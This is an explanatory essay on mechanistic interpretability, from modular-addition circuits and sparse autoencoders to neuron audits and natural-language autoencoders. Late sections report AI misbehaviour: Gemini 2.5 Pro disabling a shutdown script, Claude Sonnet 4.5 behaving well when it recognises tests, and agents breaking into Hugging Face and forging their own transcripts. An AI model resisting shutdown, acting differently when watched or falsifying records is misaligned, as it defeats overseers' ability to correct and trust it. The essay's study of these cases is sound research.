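Some trained networks contain a short method that nobody had thought to look for. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known example, a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 60 = 7 modulo 113. It has become a standard test for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover a trained network's algorithm from its weights and activations. Researchers have since explained very similar networks in different ways, and they disagree about what would show which explanation is right.

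### Adding angles

The transformer has one attention layer and 512 hidden units. It receives two numbers, a and b, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and chooses the one with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

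According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds by turning numbers into angles:

1. Replace a and b with the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. Combine these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
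3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct c gets the highest score.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, with k = 1. Each step around the circle is 360°/7, or 51.4°, so 3 becomes 154.3° and 5 becomes 257.1°. Their cosines are −0.901 and −0.223, and their sines are 0.434 and −0.975. Step 2 gives 0.201 + 0.423 = 0.62 for the cosine of the total and 0.78 for its sine. These belong to the angle 51.4°, which stands for 1, and 8 is indeed 1 modulo 7. The scores for each possible answer are:

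| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a lead of less than 0.002, so a network needs several. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

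### The evidence for the angles

The first sign was that the weights encoding the input numbers contain only six of the 56 possible frequencies at substantial strength, and later layers use only five of those six. A cosine and a sine for each of the five, ten patterns in all, describe the connections from the hidden units to the 113 scores almost perfectly.

The activations also closely match the formulas in step 2. For frequency 14, the hidden units together produce 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), and the formula requires the two coefficients to be equal. Across the ten patterns, the formulas in step 2 account for 93% to 98% of the variation. A weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

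Nanda and colleagues then removed parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's loss, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten patterns from the hidden units' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

The ablations are strong evidence for this account because they show that the network depends on these frequencies and hardly anything else. The account is less exact about individual units. A formula with a single frequency captures more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 units, but fits the other 79 less well.

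The explanation also accounted for grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with and without the five frequencies, and found that the angle method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy on new pairs then jumped as weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed what the network had memorised.

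### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some use a different method. They call the method above the Clock. It requires multiplying cosines and sines, which attention can do because it multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another. They also trained a transformer whose attention is fixed, so it can only add its two inputs before they reach the hidden units.

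That network also places the numbers on circles, but then it takes the midpoint between a and b. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. The lines divide the circle into slices, hence the name Pizza. A midpoint may lie on either side of the centre, and the network removes this ambiguity with absolute values. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the network can easily compute |s| by adding the outputs of one ReLU for s and another for −s.

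The Pizza gives answer c approximately this score:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first shrinks as a and b get further apart on the circle, because their midpoint moves towards the centre, where the slices meet. For four pairs that add up to 1 modulo 7, with k = 1, the correct answer gets these scores:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
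| 0, 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3, 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2, 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. Their "distance irrelevance" divides the spread of the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same a − b by the spread among all pairs. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention, whose scores depend heavily on a − b, and 0.85 for an ordinary transformer. They also measured whether small changes to the two inputs affect a score in the same way, as they should in the Pizza. The similarity was 99% for the fixed-attention network and 33% for the ordinary one.

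With the fixed-attention network's inputs reduced to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula for 75%. A formula for the wrong method can therefore fit fairly well, and someone who had tested only the Clock formula might have attributed the remaining 25% to noise.

Zhong and colleagues could move networks from the Pizza to the Clock by gradually turning attention on, and some networks in between may use both. A larger gap is that both methods require clean circles, which only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, had. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and how they add is still mostly unexplained.

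### Why training finds these methods

Later work has looked at where the frequencies come from. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a two-layer network learned them one at a time, starting with the strongest in its encoding of the numbers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that the random starting weights determine which frequency each hidden unit ends up with. This would explain why the network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies such as 14 and 35, which have no special role in addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the products of cosines and sines from step 2 in an image generator that takes pictures representing two numbers and draws the picture for their sum.

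*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) introduced a measure that doesn't assume particular frequencies. It averages each hidden unit's activation over all input pairs (a, b) with the same sum and calculates how much of the unit's variation remains. All of the variation remains if the unit depends only on a + b.

A proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) complicates the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza. It concerns a network whose hidden units compute

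ReLU(cos(wa + p) + cos(wb + q))

where p and q are random angles that differ from unit to unit. Each unit's weight to answer c is cos(wc + p + q). The probability that this network adds correctly approaches 1 as the number of units grows. Averaging over p and q gives each answer a score of about 0.14 × cos(w(a + b − c)), in which the difference a − b plays no part. The network only adds its inputs before the ReLUs, as the Pizza does, but its scores follow the Clock's formula. The pattern of scores therefore can't always show whether a network multiplies.

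### Two accounts of group multiplication

The Clock and the Pizza explain different networks. A harder dispute arose when two teams gave different explanations for networks of the same design, trained on the same task. The task was to combine two permutations, or rearrangements, of five items. There are 120 of these permutations, and applying one after another always gives one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and modular addition is another example.

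*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes a general version of the angle method. In this version, the network represents each permutation as a matrix, a square table of numbers. To score a possible answer c, it multiplies the matrices for a and b, then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c. The score is the trace of the final matrix, which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

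For the main matrices in their network, the trace is one less than the number of items that end up where they started after doing the two permutations and undoing c. The correct c returns all five items to their places and scores 4, and no other answer scores more than 2. The network also used a second, simpler representation, which records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. Together, the two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and keeping only that part reduced the loss by 70%. Networks from other training runs learned other sets of matrices, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general method but differ in the details.

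*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the experiment and examined the inputs to each hidden unit. Almost every unit received only a few distinct values, which depended on simple facts about each permutation, such as where it moves a particular item. The paper concluded that the network tests many simple properties of the result.

One of their examples checks whether the combined permutation moves item 5 to place 1. This happens if the first permutation moves item 5 to some place and the second moves whatever is there to place 1. The unit adds two numbers:

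| Place | First permutation moves item 5 there | Second permutation moves the item there to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The sum is zero only if the two places match. A ReLU also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed. Together, the two units give the absolute value of the sum, as in the Pizza algorithm. Twenty-five such checks, one for each item and place, are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations. Other units check whether exactly one of the two permutations is odd, which is again an exclusive-or.

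Stander and colleagues wrote that it took "extensive effort" to understand why the two interpretations differed. Part of the difficulty is that both accounts can predict the same scores. If all 25 checks count equally, the score for c is the number of items that c and the combined permutation send to the same place. This number is one more than the trace in the other account, and adding one to every score doesn't change the differences between them, so the 84.8% supports both accounts.

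The account based on matrix multiplication doesn't explain why a unit receives only five different values. The account based on checks does, but it relies on sorting permutations into sets such as "all those that move item 5 to place 1". Addition modulo a prime number like 113 has no useful sets of this kind, so the second account doesn't explain the network that started this line of research.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to combine the two accounts in what they call a ρ-set circuit. ρ is the rule that assigns a matrix to each permutation, and a ρ-set is a set of vectors (lists of numbers) that these matrices only rearrange. The main matrices above have a ρ-set of five vectors, one for each item. If a permutation moves item 5 to place 1, its matrix turns the fifth vector into the first. A unit that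 compares these vectors both uses the matrices and checks where an item goes, so both earlier accounts would be partly right.

### Shorter proofs as a test

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a proof about the network's accuracy. The idea comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which studied small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers.

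One can always prove how accurate such a network is by running it on every possible input. This needs no understanding, but it takes a long time. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Now suppose someone explains that the network gives nearly all its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. If so, a proof might only have to check that each number attracts far more attention than any smaller one, which means 2,016 pairs, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. (These figures are only an illustration.)

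This gives two ways to grade an explanation. A better understanding of the network should make the proof shorter. A more faithful explanation should bring the guaranteed accuracy closer to the real accuracy, because the proof must use a worst-case bound for anything the explanation gets wrong or leaves out. *Compact Proofs* found preliminary evidence for both.

The main obstacle is small errors with no pattern. Suppose an explanation omits 100 effects, each changing a score by 0.01, up or down. They mostly cancel, and typically add up to about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, for a total of 1.0. If the correct answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost always be right, but the proof can't guarantee it. *Compact Proofs* suggests settling for guarantees about typical cases. The transformers in the study had only an attention layer, and the proofs led to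 no really new insight into how they worked.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite the dispute over permutations as a reason for agreed standards. They consider compact proofs promising because they favor explanations with several good qualities at once. But a proof's length measures a computer's work, and a short proof may still be hard for a person to follow. Two explanations could also lead to equally good proofs.

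### How many explanations can one network have?

Méloux and colleagues found that several explanations of the same network normally tie under the tests researchers usually apply. A Rashomon set, by contrast, contains many models rather than many explanations of one model. Méloux and colleagues produced the roughly 45,500 explanations of a single exclusive-or network, described earlier, by finding circuits and then labelling their units. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that could be carrying out its steps.

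To test whether a unit matched a step of an algorithm, the researchers saved the unit's activation on one input, substituted it while running the network on another input, and checked whether the output changed as it would if the match were correct. They tried only two algorithms on the same exclusive-or network, yet 159 ways of matching the algorithms' steps to units passed every such test.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the two hidden layers from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 if they began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 if they began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when they began with circuits, and fewer than 2% did when they began with algorithms. Enumerating every circuit in a larger network is impossible, but they did it for the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, and found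 3,209.

Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. For one network, the matching algorithms included "at least one, and not both" and "neither both nor none", which state the same rule. Both match the same units, with the values 0 and 1 swapped. The explanations conflict more seriously over which unit computes a given step. In that network, either of two units could compute the "at least one" step.

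### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks that computed a logic function by chance. That isn't necessarily a failure, since such a network does compute the function. It is worse to explain something a network doesn't do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from the same research group, takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. With so many measurements, some were bound to match by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

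*Dead Salmons* tried something similar on a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. Although the network was untrained, it still turned different words into different activations, and the probe could learn which of these went with positive reviews.

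The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many random networks and see how often they do at least as well as the trained one. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

(1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

With B = 100 it can't fall below 1/101, or about 0.01. The results for three probes were:

| What the probe looked for | Better than guessing? | Better than random networks? |
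|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review (BERT) | Yes, in every layer | No, in no layer |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Yes | Only in the middle layers |
| Location of named places (Pythia-160m) | Yes | Yes, in the final layers |

The first row shows that the probe's success was no evidence that training had taught BERT to recognise whether a review is positive, though BERT may still do so. For the place names, the random networks kept the trained model's word encodings, which already contained a good deal of geography, so the test measured only what the later layers added.

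Comparison with these random networks tests for false discoveries, but it can't show which of two good explanations of a trained network is better. The angle method would probably pass easily, since nothing would make a random network favour five frequencies and fail without them. Both accounts of permutations might also pass.

### Does there have to be one true explanation?

*Dead Salmons* argues that whether an explanation is unique depends on the questions it has to answer. Imagine a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is on. A circuit with only A always gives the right output, and so does one with only B. Preferring the simpler circuit doesn't help, because they are equally simple. But if someone turns A on while X is 0, the real network outputs 1 and the circuit with only B predicts 0. Turning B on instead rules out the circuit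 with only A, which leaves only the explanation with both units. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations.

Those who believe that a network carries out one particular algorithm can accept all this, but they still need evidence that singles the algorithm out. More interventions may provide it. Others think an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it is useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

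Several explanations can also be true at once if they describe a network at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but say that it doesn't account for their results, because they compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. The idea fits the permutation networks better, where "the network multiplies matrices" describes the overall calculation, "this unit checks where item 5 goes" describes one of its parts, and the ρ-set links the two.

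The Clock and the Pizza cannot both be correct explanations of the same circle in the same network, because they imply different scores for 2 + 6 modulo 7. A network with several circles could still use the Clock on some and the Pizza on others, and a complete explanation would then have to include both.

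## Large language models: why full explanation has not been reached

Large language models can also add, and unlike the small transformers above, they can describe how they did it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the answer's approximate size, and the other works out the last digit using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95, so the model answers 95.

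When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but it doesn't match the two paths the researchers had traced, which are part of the mechanism. Claude probably learned to describe addition from people's explanations of it, and learned to do addition separately, by predicting the results of sums. Its self-report is simulatable, since anyone could follow it and get 95, but it isn't faithful to the mechanism.

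A self-report can be true, but nobody can tell whether it is from the report alone, so researchers need a way to examine the mechanism. For large models, they have only partly found one. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their tracing method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Too many parts, and no names

The exclusive-or network has six weights, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open Chinese model, has about 35 billion. Reading those weights at one per second without stopping would take about 1,100 years.

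Size alone might not matter much if each part of a language model had a clear job, since a computer could then do the reading. But no designer has labelled the parts of a trained model, whereas MYCIN's conditions had names like "gram stain" and Astra left design notes with its Breakout network. The model's hidden units, which researchers often call neurons, have only addresses such as "layer 28, neuron 2760", and somebody has to work out what each one does from its behaviour.

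Many researchers have thought that this can't be done one neuron at a time, because of superposition, the overlapping of concepts mentioned earlier. Here is how two units could store three concepts:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 |
| law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| snow | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Drawn as arrows on a sheet of paper, the concepts point in three directions, 120° apart. If several are present, their numbers add up. To read off a concept, a later unit multiplies the two activations by that concept's own two numbers, adds the results, and replaces anything negative with zero:

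| Concepts present | Activations | Reading for dog | Reading for law | Reading for snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog and law | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the scheme works perfectly when one concept is present, weakens the signal when two are, and loses it entirely when all three are. It is still worthwhile if the concepts are rare. If each is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 0.03%. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* gives this as the reason a network can overlap concepts without performing worse.

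Unit 1 responds to dogs, law and snow, so no sensible name fits it. Such units are called polysemantic, and they make the network hard to interpret.

The connections also become misleading. In the example, the presence of "dog" lowers the reading for "law" by 0.5, although the network has no use for a link between dogs and law. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such links interference weights and explain that two concepts that never occur together can still have a large weight between them. Someone who read the weights like lines of code would find many lines that do nothing useful.

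### Pulling the concepts apart

If concepts overlap, one remedy is to train a second network to separate them. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations x at some point in the model and computes a much longer list of strengths, f1, f2 and so on, none of them negative. It then rebuilds x by adding up a fixed direction d for each entry, multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

|x − (f1d1 + f2d2 + …)|² + λ(f1 + f2 + …)

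The first term measures how far the sum is from x. The second, weighted by λ, pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few entries are active at a time. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each entry and try to name it.

An autoencoder trained on the two units above might find "dog", "law" and "snow", but it might find something else. When "dog" and "law" are both present, rebuilding the activations from those two entries takes two strengths of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A fourth entry pointing exactly halfway between them would need only one strength of 1, for a penalty of λ. If texts about dog law are common enough, the autoencoder will reach a lower loss with an entry for them, whether or not the model itself uses such a concept.

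The rebuilt activations were also inaccurate, at least in the early years. Replacing a language model's activations at one layer with those rebuilt by one of the best autoencoders of the time made the model worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that it then performed about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

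Attribution graphs, the method behind the addition study, are meant to show how the concepts interact. They use a variant called a transcoder, which usually learns to reproduce the output of a layer of hidden units from its input (nuppal, 2026, *Tracing Feature Circuits*). Researchers replace the layers with transcoders, run a single prompt, and draw a graph of the active entries and how much each one contributes to the next. For 36 + 59, one entry stands for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

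These graphs leave out a good deal. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce goes into the graph as an error term, which affects the answer but has no interpretation. The graphs in the addition study also took the attention pattern as given, so they could show that information had moved from "36" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "36". nuppal's project is an attempt to explain attention patterns in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using separate transcoders for queries and keys. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so the graph for 36 + 59 doesn't establish that the same paths handle 36 + 590.

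### Were the neurons readable all along?

This machinery would be much less necessary if single neurons had clear functions. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they mostly do. He is partly correcting himself, since he helped write the 2020 article that made superposition well known.

The article's main example came from the image network InceptionV1. A car detector appeared to spread its signal across several dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could read it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

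Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable. He retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its design, leaving its size and training data unchanged, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then varied the network's size 300-fold and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds. This counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they run out of room.

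For language models the reversal is just as large. In 2023 a study of a small model scored the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and classify roughly 90% of the poles as having one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He thinks much of what looks like a random mixture comes from how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

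Percentages like these depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata accepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give an example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. These inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both contexts it makes the word "John" more likely, so it has one job if judged by its effect. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment about 1% of the time or less.

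Judging a neuron by its effect may be the better method, since the effect is what the rest of the network receives. It is also more lenient, because a description such as "adds John" doesn't have to specify when the neuron will fire.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents describe individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then gave the descriptions to another model. Using only a neuron's description, that model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Distinguishing them from similar passages would be harder. In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with simulated ones, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

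Tigges and colleagues also found that the model performs almost as well using only a few neurons at a time. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons (the experts). When the researchers kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations within the chosen experts for each token and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

Most replies to Goodfire have been about how widely its result applies. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a writer called inneratom-ai pointed out that the 7.8% comes from one model and leaves out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. inneratom-ai then measured 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3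 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

This doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But it shows how far that claim is from explaining the model. If every one of those 286,000 neurons had an accurate label, a reader would have a very long list for a single token and would still have to work out how the items combine.

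*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by testingthewaters, argues that descriptions of neurons have to hold up on strange inputs as well as ordinary ones, because people want to understand these models mainly in case they behave badly in situations nobody foresaw. The post proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to break a model's safety training, and on patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. It also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour any better than reading the prompt would.

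Cammarata has probably shown that the field gave up on single neurons too early. The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest, because Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text, usually less well than trained classifiers, and to steer a model's behaviour, about as well as trained methods.

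### Two laboratories change their aims

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach, and that the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

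In one of the team's examples, Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of bad behaviour had dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of the network to do this, and a sparse autoencoder worked no better than their simpler method.

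The team's other reason for changing course was its experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations, and later felt it had learned rather little. Smaller errors were better, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for any particular purpose. The team learned more from practical tasks. For instance, it had expected classifiers built on autoencoders to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they generally didn't. Autoencoders were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it has learned any facts about a person.

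The team now starts with a task that has a measurable result and tries the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the team read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems or shutting down took priority. They added a line to the prompt saying that shutting down took priority, and the model always complied.

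One commenter on the post objected that the most important discoveries rarely start from a plan for how they will be useful, and asked readers to imagine holding Newton or Darwin to such a plan. The team had anticipated this kind of objection. They think it might be right, disagree among themselves about how much, and want some of the field to continue open-ended work. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh argues that the compromise is the mistake, and that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measured score.

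Anthropic's team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the old goal as fully understanding a network's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. A complete account had proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, along with descriptions of models at other levels of detail.

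Lindsey's reasons concern urgency more than failure. Developers have relied on reading what a model writes while it reasons, but this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Models have also caused incidents, such as attacks on other people's computer systems, and investigators want to know what led to them.

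Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes an investigation conducted without any view of the model's internals. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had looked into how to forge their own transcripts, and the investigators found that they had forged parts of roughly 7% of those examined. Nobody seems to have examined the model's activations. Henry thinks this was partly because the tools for analyzing such long and complicated episodes are still at an early stage.

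### Turning activations into sentences

Lindsey reports more success with translating activations into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though not as a main line of defence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced one of these in May. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the stage in the middle is a piece of English instead of a list of strengths. The method uses two further copies of the language model:

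1. The verbaliser receives one activation vector (the list of numbers at one token) and writes a short text about it.
2. The reconstructor receives only that text and tries to produce the original vector.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for texts from which the reconstructor gets close, and the reconstructor learns to get closer.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

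FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. By this measure, the text carries most of the information in the activation, but 20% to 40% of the variation is missing.

One test used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written any of the second line, the text for its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited that text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two vectors and added it to Claude's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This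 is good evidence that the text described something the model was using, although the edit worked only about half the time and some of the new lines were odd.

The texts have also led to discoveries that researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

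Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder trial, in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive researchers had trained into a version of Claude. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the texts and less than 3% of the time with other tools, so even with the texts it usually failed.

### A good score for a false sentence

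Claude's account of carrying the one was never tested with a reconstruction score. But the score only measures whether a text is enough to rebuild the activation, and a false text can be enough. If a verbaliser wrote "carrot" whenever an activation was about law, and a reconstructor had learned to turn "carrot" back into the activation for law, they would score perfectly while every text misled the reader. The formula for FVE does not prevent this kind of private code.

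The texts stay readable mainly because of how training starts. Before the reinforcement learning, both copies are trained on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that used implausible practice texts from the outset. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A high reconstruction score is therefore almost no evidence that the statements are true. That evidence has to come from other tests, such as the edited couplet.

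Ordinary versions make mistakes too, usually smaller ones. In one text, the verbaliser quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. In another, it named a particular king when the prompt mentioned only his dynasty. Training could fail to remove this kind of mistake because, if the activation mostly encodes the dynasty, the name of any of its kings will point the reconstructor in roughly the right direction.

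Unlike an invented king, which anyone can catch by reading the prompt, a false statement about what the model was considering is hard to catch because there is nothing to compare it with. For example, the texts suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The benchmark figure is higher, as one would expect, which is reassuring, but no one can check the 26% itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the texts for neighbouring tokens, and they look for confirmation by other methods before relying on a claim.

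Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies almost exactly here, because some of the sentences are wrong and the reader doesn't know which. The texts seem most useful for suggesting where to look, as they did with the Russian answers, though the faulty data was the conclusive evidence in that case.

### Planting the answer first

When there is no known answer to check an explanation against, researchers can train a model to follow a known rule and see who can find it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) did this 720 times, each time training a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to follow a random decision tree. Each tree used one to four of ten labelled facts. In one illustration, an AI agent breaks a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

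The researchers also trained some models to explain their answers by stating the rule they actually used, and others to state a false rule based on entirely different facts, such as the user's trust score. The remaining models had no training in explanation.

An AI investigator then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the other 90. It could also be given either the model's own explanation or the output of an interpretability tool run on the same ten cases. This setup separates what the tool adds from what the investigator could learn by asking the model. If an investigator with a tool does well on an ordinary model, asking the model might have revealed the answer too.

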